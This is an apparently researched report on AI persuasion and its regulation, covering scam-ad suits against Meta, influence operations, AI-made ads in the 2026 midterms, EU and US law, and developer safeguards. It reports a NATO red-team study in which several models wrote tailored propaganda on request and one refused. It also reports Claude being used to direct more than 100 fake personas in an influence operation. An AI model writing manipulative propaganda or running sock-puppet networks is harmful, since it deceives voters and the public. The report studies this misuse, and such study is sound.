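American courts have so far treated writing an ad differently from choosing its audience. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. On March 24, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg ruled on two suits over stock scams. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the false claims. According to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, Seeborg found that Section 230 did not protect Meta if this was true, and cited Horwitz's test as an example. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs objected to how Meta's algorithms had promoted ads that used their likenesses. Seeborg dismissed that case, calling the algorithms "content neutral".

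The investors' brief success ended in June, when Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law barred the state-law claims. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, which also covers the *Bouck* dismissal. None of these rulings established whether Meta's AI had written the ads. American Banker reports that a suit by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, whose likeness scammers had used, survived on similar grounds in 2024 and went on to the exchange of evidence.

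The US Virgin Islands also sued Meta in December 2025. The Consumer Federation of America and California's Santa Clara County sued in 2026, as did Rhode Island in October of that year. Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers, and wants the company to give up its profits from the scam ads. Winters, who writes for the Consumer Federation, reports that Meta has asked a court to dismiss the federation's case, relying partly on its terms of service and Section 230.

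On December 3, 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam ads that users in the EU saw billions of times. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. Meta can still respond before a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue of just over $200 billion.

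The European Commission suggests remedies such as verifying advertisers, making scams easier to report and training reviewers, but does not specifically ask Meta to change how it predicts clicks. When predicting what a person will click on, Meta could ignore that person's past clicks on ads it has since removed as fraudulent. Clicking on one scam would then be less likely to lead Meta to show Ben another, and the shoe company would lose very little.

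## Influence operations and the 2026 US midterms: what campaigns have done

Propagandists who buy Facebook ads get the use of Meta's click predictor, as fraudsters do. It is harder to tell whether anyone spreading misinformation has deliberately used a model to score drafts for persuasiveness and choose between them. The leaks and threat reports described here contain no clear case of this. Researchers have shown how AI could help with targeted propaganda, but that only establishes that it is possible. Leaked documents describe companies that offered such help to governments, but those companies had reason to exaggerate.

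### A NATO exercise without any readers

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence is a research center in Latvia that studies propaganda but does not speak for NATO. For its study *AI in Precision Persuasion*, Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts (2024) played the part of an adversary, a method called red-teaming. They planned a campaign about the farmers' protests then taking place across Europe, aimed at people who opposed the protesters.

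The researchers collected about 679,000 posts from 1,674 accounts on Facebook, X and the Russian network VKontakte. They used a language model to group the users by attitude and suggest what might change their minds. For example, the Facebook group cared about the environment and thought right-wing extremists had hijacked the protests, while the X group complained about disruption and economic damage. They then used five models to write messages for these groups, some conciliatory and some angry.

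Claude 3 Sonnet refused even the conciliatory version. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro cooperated until the researchers asked for offensive and violent messages. The open models, Llama 3 and Grok-1, never refused. All five are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

The personality profiling added almost nothing. The researchers had a model score each group's agreeableness from -1 to 1, and all three groups scored -0.5. They had selected people who did not support the protesters, and they judged agreeableness largely by how far a group opposed another group. The scores therefore mostly reflect how the researchers selected the groups, and are no basis for sending them different messages.

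Haiduchyk and colleagues write that a limited amount of data was enough to generate "powerful messages tailored to a narrow audience". They did not report posting the messages or showing them to test readers, and no model ranked the drafts by expected effect. The exercise shows that models could write propaganda for a described audience, but not that it would persuade anyone.

One of the published examples suggests why a test would have been useful. The campaign was supposed to make opponents more sympathetic to the farmers. GPT-4o wrote an angry message for users of X that attacked the government, as the researchers had requested, but also blamed farmers for throwing everyone's lives into chaos. If the message had persuaded readers, it might well have hardened their opposition to the farmers. In another example, Gemini wrote that most farmers simply wanted fair prices, although the researchers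 had given it no information about how many were extremists.

The same study also looked for real campaigns and found traces of AI in TikTok and Facebook ads that promoted political parties and encouraged farmers to protest. It also found signs of coordination in a set of anti-Ukrainian posts about pesticides. This is evidence that propagandists used AI to make content, but it does not show how they chose what to publish.

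### Two leaks from inside the business

In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported on internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers at Vanderbilt University had obtained the files, which describe a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles and writes propaganda to match them. According to the researchers, GoLaxy had been active in Hong Kong and Taiwan and had gathered data on at least 117 members of the US Congress. The company denied building bot networks or psychological profiles.

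Of the documented operations, GoLaxy's system comes closest to a persuasion predictor, because it supposedly works out which message suits which person. But the published accounts from the *Times* and the Vanderbilt researchers include no test of whether tailored messages changed more minds than ordinary ones. In a study where GPT-4 tailored political messages to Americans' real traits, those messages were on average no more persuasive than its generic ones. GoLaxy may have better data than that study used, but it could have a detailed profile of someone without knowing what will persuade them.

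The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American and European sanctions, helped run Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that copied the websites of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and filled the copies with false articles. In September 2024, several European news organizations reported on the company's leaked files, and the US Justice Department released others when it seized 32 of the campaign's domains.

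The agency mostly counted its own output. It claimed, for example, to have posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who studied the files, concluded that the agency exaggerated its influence to please its funders, partly by presenting Western news coverage of Doppelganger as proof of success. One of the agency's goals was to raise support for the far-right party AfD in Germany. The party rose in the polls in 2023, but inflation, immigration and an unpopular government could explain the rise on their own.

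The agency's Facebook ads are a better measure of its reach. In January 2025 the research groups Check First, Reset Tech and AI Forensics reported that the agency had placed more than 8,000 ads in a little over a year. The ads had brought Meta about $338,000 and attracted about 123,000 clicks, or $2.75 per click and roughly 15 clicks per ad. Meta's auction presumably helped the agency reach people who were likely to click, so the agency did benefit from a predictor, but the same one that every advertiser gets.

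The agency could have used clicks to find out which messages worked best, but 15 clicks are too few to compare two similar ads, because chance alone typically shifts such a count by about 4. Pooling many ads with the same message would have made the comparison more reliable, though clicks don't measure changes of opinion.

### What AI companies report about misuse

AI companies can examine what people ask their models to do, so they might notice persuasion prediction that outsiders would miss. Their threat reports from 2024 and 2025 mostly describe people using AI to write, translate and manage fake accounts:

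- In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads across platforms, the news media and public life.
- In January 2025 Google reported that propagandists used Gemini for research, translation, inventing personas and finding ways to reach more people. Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of this use.
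- In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake personas. Claude decided when they should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.
- In May 2025 Meta reported removing networks from Iran, China and Romania before they had built real audiences. The Romanian network had 658 Facebook accounts and had spent about $177,000 on ads, and about 18,300 accounts followed its pages.

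In the case Anthropic reported, a model made tactical decisions as well as writing text. But it matched each persona's behavior to that persona's supposed politics, which doesn't require predicting how readers will respond. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that the staff of another operation, probably Chinese, had used ChatGPT to write their own performance reviews. The reviews described how the staff ran the operation, and staff would be expected to report a measured effect on opinion in such reviews if they had one.

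All these figures measure how far an operation spread, not how many people it persuaded. On the Breakout Scale, a post that a million people share as a joke could score higher than one that changes the minds of half its 200 readers. The companies also see only what happens on their own services, where they can mistake a request to simulate a reader for ordinary survey research.

### AI-made ads in the midterms

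American political campaigns used AI much more openly in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaigns. By October 11, 2026, it had counted more than $137 million spent on 220 videos (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). By mid-November, the total had reached $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, citing an article by Poynter, a journalism institute).

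The October count includes any video made at least partly with AI, even if AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake, so $137 million is not the amount spent on misinformation. It is also a small part of political ad spending. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts spending for the two parties' Senate candidates at $463 million in the two weeks to October 11, over three times the total spending counted for AI-made ads by then.

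Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the AI-made ads and 88% of the spending on them. Travis Ridout, who codirects the project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters were more likely to be neutral or favorable toward such ads. Shuham (2026) reports in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* that Democrats mostly avoided AI-made ads and tried to use their opponents' ads against them.

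Some of the best-known examples come from the Texas Senate race. During the Republican primary, state attorney general Ken Paxton paid for a 40-second video of fellow Republican Senator John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett. Deseret News (2026) called the video obviously fabricated. Paxton later ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. Talarico responded with an ad accusing Paxton and his allies of using AI to lie to voters. Shuham reports that another Talarico ad, which attacked Paxton over data centers, included the line "Made by humans, not AI".

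An ad from the National Republican Senatorial Committee is a less clear-cut case because it combined real quotations with fake footage. According to PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, the ad showed Talarico reading aloud posts that he had written on X. A viewer who checked the quotations would find them accurate but could still get a false impression of how Talarico had said them. Fakes also targeted Republicans, and not all of them came from Democrats' opponents. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* describes an ad in Maine's race for governor that showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

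More than 70% of the AI-made videos counted by October did not disclose the use of AI. In an earlier count, reported in Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), 69% of the ads had no disclaimer by September 4, and these ads accounted for 78% of the spending. On average, campaigns had therefore spent about 60% more on an undisclosed ad than on a disclosed one.

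The true share of ads without a disclaimer is probably even higher. The researchers found ads partly by searching for disclaimers, so they were more likely to miss an ad without one, especially if its AI footage looked ordinary. No federal rule requires a label, and state laws vary (Ridout and Franz, 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*). Viewers would learn from a label how a campaign made the ad, but not whether a model had helped choose it.

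### Simulated voters in campaign offices

There is some evidence that campaigns used AI to predict voters' reactions. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (April 2026) reports that Republican strategists were simulating voters' attitudes to events such as the Iran war and scanning social media for changes in opinion. It names two simulators, Aaru and MiroFish, and reports that Aaru can test ads. It does not name a campaign that used either one to choose which ad to run.

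Simulating opinion about a war resembles polling, whereas choosing the best of 20 attack ads is best-of-N selection, and a simulator could be good at one task but poor at the other. In the studies of simulated audiences, models sometimes did no better than chance at predicting which of two images would get more clicks.

Still, at least one campaign has probably tried using a model to predict which ads will persuade. Campaigns already pay for randomized tests of their ads, and those that use AI to make many versions have even more reason to want a cheaper way to choose among them. But this incentive is weaker evidence than a record of a campaign using such a model.

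Campaign professionals seem to value AI more for work that voters never see. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a survey of campaign consultants in which only 15% said that generating creative content had been a valuable use of AI. Before the midterm year, the Republican consultant David Kanevsky told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that AI would show up "in the background of how campaigns are being run" instead of in ads. AI did appear in ads, contrary to his prediction, and the public would have seen little of any background use.

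Neither party's use of a simulator would be harmful in itself. A campaign could use one to test 20 accurate descriptions of its tax policy, as campaigns already do with focus groups. Using one for the Bible ad would be harmful, because it could help find the invented speech that would damage Talarico most. These accounts contain no evidence that Paxton's campaign used a simulator.

### Whether the ads swayed voters

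NPR reported in November 2026 that the AI-made ads had not swayed voters. This is difficult to establish from an election, because nobody knows how the same people would have voted without the ads. A candidate who ran them and lost, for example, might have lost by more without them. Comparing races with and without AI-made ads does not solve the problem, because parties put their money into close and important races.

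Voters' own accounts are also weak evidence of whether a campaign influenced them. Someone who recognizes a video as fake may honestly say that it had no effect and still think less of the person in it. Cailin O'Connor, who studies the philosophy of knowledge at the University of California, Irvine, makes this point in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Ridout similarly warns that voters who know an ad is AI-generated may still be influenced by its false claims. These are reasonable expectations, not measurements of what happened in 2026.

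An experiment would be the right way to find out, but the effect of a single ad may be too small to detect. In surveys, the average ad in 2020 down-ballot races moved vote choice by 1.2 percentage points. Hewitt and colleagues' errata suggest that effects in the field are about a hundredth of that for those races. If so, and if an AI-made ad works as well as the average one, seeing it once would move vote choice by 0.012 points, or about 120 people per million.

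An experiment that simply compared the votes of two groups would need about 270 million people in each to detect that reliably, far more than vote in any American election. Information about past votes would lower the number, and showing people the ad many times might produce a larger effect, but a typical survey would still have no chance of detecting it. AI-made ads could therefore have worked as well as ordinary ads without anyone noticing, though a shift of several points in the vote would have been much easier to see.

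For this reason, the judgment that the ads did not sway voters is plausible for large effects but unproven for small ones. It also has little bearing on persuasion prediction, because a campaign may have made an ad with AI and never tested it, or used a model to score 20 scripts and filmed the best one with real actors.

The ads may have done harm without changing many votes. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Axios that the bigger danger is that dishonest people will dismiss real footage as fake. Ridout worries that some voters will stop believing anything and that candidates will spend their time correcting fabrications instead of explaining their policies. A persuasion predictor trained on vote choice would not measure these effects.

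### Why documented use is so rare

One explanation is that propagandists usually find it harder to get people to see a message, pay attention to it and trust its source than to make the message good. The Facebook stories about COVID-19 vaccines differed far more in how many people saw them than in how much they persuaded each reader, and many users of the chatbot that covertly argued about basic income never raised the subject. According to PolitiFact, people with large followings could spread misleading messages without AI in 2024.

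A predictor can do little for a sender with a small audience, such as the Social Design Agency. Even if each of the 123,000 clicks on its ads came from a different person, and the article behind each click shifted opinion by 1.5 percentage points, as a single piece of vaccine misinformation did in surveys, the ads would have changed only about 1,800 minds. For political ads, using a predictor with r = 0.5 to choose from 20 drafts would increase persuasion by roughly 50%. The same gain for the agency's articles would have changed about 900 more minds, spread over several countries.

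The other explanation is that successful use would leave no visible evidence. A post that a model picked from 20 drafts looks like any other post. Even AI-written text is hard to recognize. When Haiduchyk and colleagues tried three leading detectors on ten AI-generated German texts, the best one caught seven and another caught none. A perfect detector would still show only whether AI wrote a message. To find out how a campaign chose the message, an investigator would need the rejected drafts and their scores, which the campaign has no reason to publish.

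The first explanation better fits the evidence from the operations of 2022 to 2024. The Social Design Agency wanted to impress its clients, and a measured change in opinion would have impressed them more than a count of comments. Its internal files rely on output and publicity, so it probably had no good way to measure persuasion, let alone predict it. The agency was incompetent and doesn't represent every propagandist, but leaks are among the few sources that could have revealed a better method.

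That evidence is much weaker for 2026, because an operation could now use open models to score its drafts in private. The lack of documented cases is also weak evidence about American campaigns, whose internal files have not leaked in the same way. These campaigns have more to gain from a predictor than the Social Design Agency did, because they can afford to show the winning ad to millions of people. If 5 million people each saw an ad once, and it moved vote choice by 0.012 percentage points, choosing an ad that was 50% more effective would add about 300 votes. That would matter only in an extremely close race, but the improvement would cost the campaign almost nothing.

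## EU and US law on manipulative AI and political advertising

Neither the EU nor the United States bans persuasion predictors themselves. Whether using one is legal depends on the message, the data used for targeting and the harm that may follow. Suppose three customers use the same predictor. A shoe company chooses an ad for a running shoe. A political party uses each voter's traits to choose which of several truthful ads about its tax policy to show them. A propagandist looks for the most convincing version of a false claim that a common childhood vaccine causes brain damage, and aims it at anxious parents.

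### The AI Act's two bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act includes two bans that concern persuasion, both of which have applied since February 2, 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. Both bans apply only if the system aims to materially distort someone's behavior, or does so, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Neither ban depends on how much computation was used to train a model, so both apply to models as small as Adobe's.

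The table applies these conditions to the three customers, following the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the law differently.

| Condition | Shoe ad | Truthful election ad | False vaccine claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Usually not, but possible if the ad works through shame | Probably not, if the targeting is lawful and open | Yes |
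| Material distortion of behavior | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, if parents refuse the vaccine because of it |
| Significant harm reasonably likely | No | Hard to show | Plausible, to the child |
| Vulnerability listed in Article 5(1)(b) | No | Not unless the party targets one | Usually not |

On the Commission's reading, the ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation, so if the shoe company's top-scoring draft happens to work through shame, the marketer's lack of intent is no defense. A system can fall under the ban even if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because training rewarded them. This is closer to El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues, who require intent. However, the Act uses the word "purposefully", and a court could give it more weight than the Commission does. The Commission also exempts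 "merely incidental" manipulation if the developer has taken suitable precautions.

The Commission distinguishes lawful persuasion from manipulation mainly by its openness and respect for people's choices. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it gives people accurate information and lets them see what the system is trying to do. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalizes it to people's preferences. The Commission's example of manipulation is a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The party's ad therefore counts as lawful persuasion if voters can find out why they are seeing it.

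To be material, a distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Regulators can act before this happens, because the technique only has to be capable of causing it. They normally consider its effect on the average member of the targeted group, but can consider particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalized. A propagandist therefore couldn't defend a highly personalized message by arguing that most parents would have ignored it.

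Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The Commission considers that the ban does not cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the users' health benefits. By the same reasoning, a health agency could send anxious smokers the pictures that frighten them most. Harm to voters is difficult to fit under this condition because the relevant harms are mainly physical, psychological and financial. Someone who loses their vote because of a false instruction has not obviously suffered any of these. However, the Commission mentions elections as a sensitive context and allows broader harm to society to count alongside harm to individuals.

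The vaccine claim comes closest to meeting every condition. The Act counts harm to another person, so a child's illness qualifies even though the message deceived the parent. But one ad is unlikely to change a given parent's decision. If the ad worked as well as the vaccine misinformation in Allen and colleagues' surveys, it would change the intentions of about 15,000 in a million parents, or about 150 if effects in the field were a hundredth as large. The Commission treats the number of people harmed as relevant, which favors judging the campaign as a whole instead of each viewing of the ad.

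Article 5(1)(b) would add little protection for these parents. The Commission reads "social or economic situation" as covering groups such as people in extreme poverty, migrants and ethnic minorities, and excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone can experience them. Ordinary anxiety about a child's health is similar. A long-term anxiety disorder could count as a disability, but a propagandist who targets all worried parents is not specifically exploiting that disability. Under the Commission's reading, Article 5(1)(a) can cover the exploitation of other weaknesses. The shoe company could violate Article 5(1)(b) by aiming ruinous loans for its shoes at people in poor neighborhoods, but not by targeting people according to the phone they own or how often they travel.

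### Whether the law covers a tool that only scores

A persuasion predictor gives its user a number and shows nothing to the audience. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits a system that "deploys" a manipulative technique, which seems to describe the system that writes or delivers the message. The Commission says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because the fines are high. The chapter on manipulation in its guidelines gives no example of a tool that only scores messages.

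There is also a good argument that the ban applies, because the Commission interprets "use" broadly, to include building an AI system into a larger process and misusing it in ways its developer could not have foreseen. If the propagandist connects the predictor to software that writes, selects and posts the vaccine claim automatically, the whole arrangement looks like a system that deploys deception, and the ban probably covers it. If the propagandist instead reads 20 scores and posts the highest-scoring version by hand, the predictor influences the parents only through a human choice, and the ban may well not cover it, even though the parents would see the same post.

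Annex III of the AI Act classifies AI systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which brings requirements such as risk management and human oversight. It exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for organizing or optimizing a campaign from an administrative or logistical point of view. This suggests that legislators had considered the difference between systems that voters encounter and those used behind the scenes. Voters never see a persuasiveness score, so a party could claim the exemption for its predictor, although choosing the most persuasive message is not really an administrative or logistical task. Article 5 has no such exemption, which could mean that it covers tools used behind the scenes or that the word "deploys" already excludes them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, which were due to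 apply from August 2026, but did not propose changing either ban on manipulation.

Developers have duties even when a customer causes the harm. The European Commission expects them not to sell systems that are reasonably likely to be used directly for a prohibited practice, and to take feasible precautions against foreseeable misuse. A company selling a predictor would at least need to forbid such uses in its terms. These duties also apply to models released under an open license.

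The Act doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so a laboratory can study which false messages persuade people. It also excludes AI used exclusively for national security, which could cover a government's influence operation. A private person who uses a predictor to spread rumors as a hobby may have no duties under the Act, unless the activity is criminal.

### Consent and labels for political ads

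The EU regulates the party's ad mainly through *Regulation (EU) 2024/900*, which has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Political ads must carry a label and, according to the European Commission, show who paid for them and how much. A fuller notice gives further details, and publishers must keep it for seven years, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. If the party targeted the ad, it must also describe the main targeting criteria and any use of AI.

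In the EU, a political party can use personal data to target online ads only if it collected the data from the voters themselves and those voters explicitly consented to its use specifically for political advertising. The party cannot target anyone known to be at least a year below voting age. It also cannot profile people using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or political opinions, even with consent.

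The ban on using political opinions could matter more than the limits on collecting detailed profiles. In the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, targeting by a single trait such as party worked as well as targeting by several, so the ban stops EU campaigns from using one of the traits most likely to help. A campaign could try to infer voters' opinions from other facts, but this is unlikely to be a reliable way around the ban, because the regulation's introductory text, reproduced in Europalov's *Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) 2024/900*, mentions inferred data that reveal political opinions.

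The regulation does not stop the party from using a predictor to find the single ad that works best across all voters. That involves no targeting, so the party would apparently not have to disclose the predictor. Since most experiments found that targeting added little to a strong general message, campaigns remain free to pursue most of the gain from prediction. The regulation protects voters' data and lets them see who is behind an ad, but it was not designed to limit how persuasive an ad can be.

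The rules had their biggest practical effect when Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop before the rules took effect. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop in early October, and included ads on social issues as well as elections. Both companies blamed operational difficulties and legal uncertainty. Politicians could still post without paying, but the party in this example lost the two largest places to buy targeted ads. The propagandist lost much less, because they were never likely to label a false vaccine claim as political.

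### Sensitive data, minors and ad archives

The Digital Services Act applies to both commercial and political ads on platforms. Platforms must label ads, identify the advertiser and explain the main reasons a person was shown them. They may not target ads at anyone using profiling based on sensitive data. If they are reasonably certain that a person is a minor, they may not use any profiling to target ads at them. These rules would prohibit a platform from using its records to target ads at teenagers who feel "worthless", which Facebook's leaked strategy document suggested was possible.

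Health data are a sensitive category, and the Court of Justice has held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal such information only indirectly. Using browsing records to build a list of anxious parents would therefore probably be illegal. But a click predictor can find the same parents without such a list, just as it can find likely scam victims, and a regulator would have difficulty proving that the system had used health data.

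The largest platforms must also keep a public archive of their ads, with the content, the payer, the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached, until a year after each ad last ran. Researchers can use an archive to find, for example, an advertiser that ran 2,000 versions of the same claim, which strongly suggests systematic testing. The archive doesn't include drafts that a predictor rejected before publication, or their scores. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including a deficient ad archive, and accepted promises from TikTok to improve its own.

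### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

EU consumer law already prohibits misleading ads, without requiring proof of significant harm. If the shoe company falsely advertised that its shoe cured arthritis, it would break the law even if nobody was hurt. On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the main directive in this area with the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that the package would let the Commission itself impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, whereas it now only coordinates national authorities.

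Article 12 of the proposal would extend the Digital Services Act's limits on profiling to advertisers outside online platforms. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment went further, with a general ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. The Commission left this ban out of Article 12. It could have protected anxious parents from personalized ads for a fake "vaccine detox", even without proof that the seller had used health data.

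Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the new prohibitions but argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances but question the proposal's scope and coherence. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. They would cover only businesses dealing with consumers, so they would not apply to propagandists who aren't selling anything.

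### False advertising and false speech in the United States

American law is also stricter with commercial advertisers than with propagandists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a commercial claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It does not have to prove intent, so a company is responsible for a false claim even if its model invented the claim or a predictor helped find the best wording. In 2012 Skechers agreed to pay $40 million to settle FTC charges that it had made unfounded claims about its toning shoes, including that they helped people lose weight.

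The FTC could also pursue the seller of a fake vaccine detox, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. It generally couldn't act against someone who spreads false claims about vaccines without selling anything. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely because it is false. The government can still punish some lies, such as fraud and defamation, but a general claim about a vaccine is usually neither.

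Lies about how to vote are easier to prohibit. The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. But proving a crime can be difficult under older laws. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images that looked like ads for Hillary Clinton and told people to vote for her by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. A federal appeals court reversed the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy.

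A political party's truthful, targeted ad is legal in the United States, and Congress would probably struggle to impose the EU's rules on it. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing unless the doctors agreed. The Court treated the restriction as a burden on speech. A federal rule requiring campaigns to get voters' consent before targeting them would face the same objection, and courts usually protect political speech more strongly than marketing.

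### State laws on AI in election ads

More than two dozen US states have laws on AI-made or deceptively altered election media. Some prohibit certain fakes close to an election, while others require a disclaimer. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Covington lawyer Shapanka sees no consensus among the states. These differences and the lack of a federal rule help explain why so many AI-made videos in the midterms carried no disclosure.

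Courts have blocked several of these laws. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez struck down two California laws challenged by plaintiffs including the maker of an AI parody of Kamala Harris. He ruled that a law requiring large platforms to block deceptive election content conflicted with Section 230, and that a law banning the distribution of such content around elections violated the First Amendment.

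Montana's law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The political committee Accountability in State Government had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photos of candidates in its flyers. Three candidates complained, and the state's election regulator began investigating. The committee sued, and on September 16, 2026, federal judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continues.

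According to *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, on the lawsuit-tracking site AI Challenge Watch, Watters found that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint. Montana therefore had to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Watters accepted protecting elections as a compelling purpose but found that the law was not narrowly tailored. The order protects only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the order let the committee and Bartel run the AI-generated ads they had planned for the general election.

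None of the laws described here would apply to the use of a predictor, even if every state law survived, because they regulate how a campaign makes an image or video. A campaign could use a predictor to score 20 false scripts, then film the highest-scoring one with human actors, without needing an AI disclaimer. An honest campaign might need one if it used AI to generate a background.

### Vague thresholds, lawful speech and foreign senders

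Critics can fairly object that the AI Act's term "significant harm" is too vague for a company to know in advance whether it is breaking the law. The Commission lists factors for assessing harm, including how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and notes that other EU laws use the same concept. These factors help in extreme cases, but they don't settle how to judge a message that reaches millions and is very unlikely to change any one person's decision, which is the usual situation for a persuasion predictor. Consumer law is clearer because it has no such threshold, but it doesn't cover political or ideological messages.

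Rules on political advertising can also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Defenders of the EU regulation can reply that it leaves campaigns free to say what they like. *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, published by PubAffairs Bruxelles, reports that the regulation also excludes editorial content and views that people express in a personal capacity. These points answer the charge of censorship better than the complaint about practical effects. Although Google and Meta chose to withdraw, a new party with few followers still lost a cheap way to reach voters, while a well-known politician could keep posting to an existing audience. In the United States, a narrower law against false voting instructions would avoid much of this problem because it would leave satire and ordinary attacks alone.

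Foreign propagandists are the hardest to deter, because fines have little effect on an organization with no assets in the EU. The AI Act applies to users abroad if their system's output is used in the EU, but that is of little help if nobody can identify or reach them. The political advertising regulation instead bars intermediaries from providing advertising services to sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote, as EUbusiness explains. This approach is more promising because platforms have revenue that regulators can reach. However, it depends on the platform recognizing the customer, and the Social Design Agency placed ads with Meta even after the EU had sanctioned it. The ban also does not stop propagandists who post without paying for ads.

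## Safeguards by AI developers, researchers and the advertising industry

Developers, researchers and advertisers can limit the misuse of persuasion predictors without waiting for a law. A developer can close a customer's account or train a model to refuse some requests, a researcher can withhold data, and an advertiser can reject a misleading draft. Most of these safeguards are voluntary, so they work only on people who accept them or who can't get what they want elsewhere.

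### Persuasion in OpenAI's risk frameworks

OpenAI keeps a list of dangerous abilities that it tests for before releasing a model. The first version, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. At the time, OpenAI said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). It rated GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 as medium for persuasion, and would have had to reduce the risk of a model rated one level higher before releasing it.

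OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the list of abilities the company tracks. OpenAI now tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must have a plausible route to harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that the same people could not have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit these criteria, without going through them one by one. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

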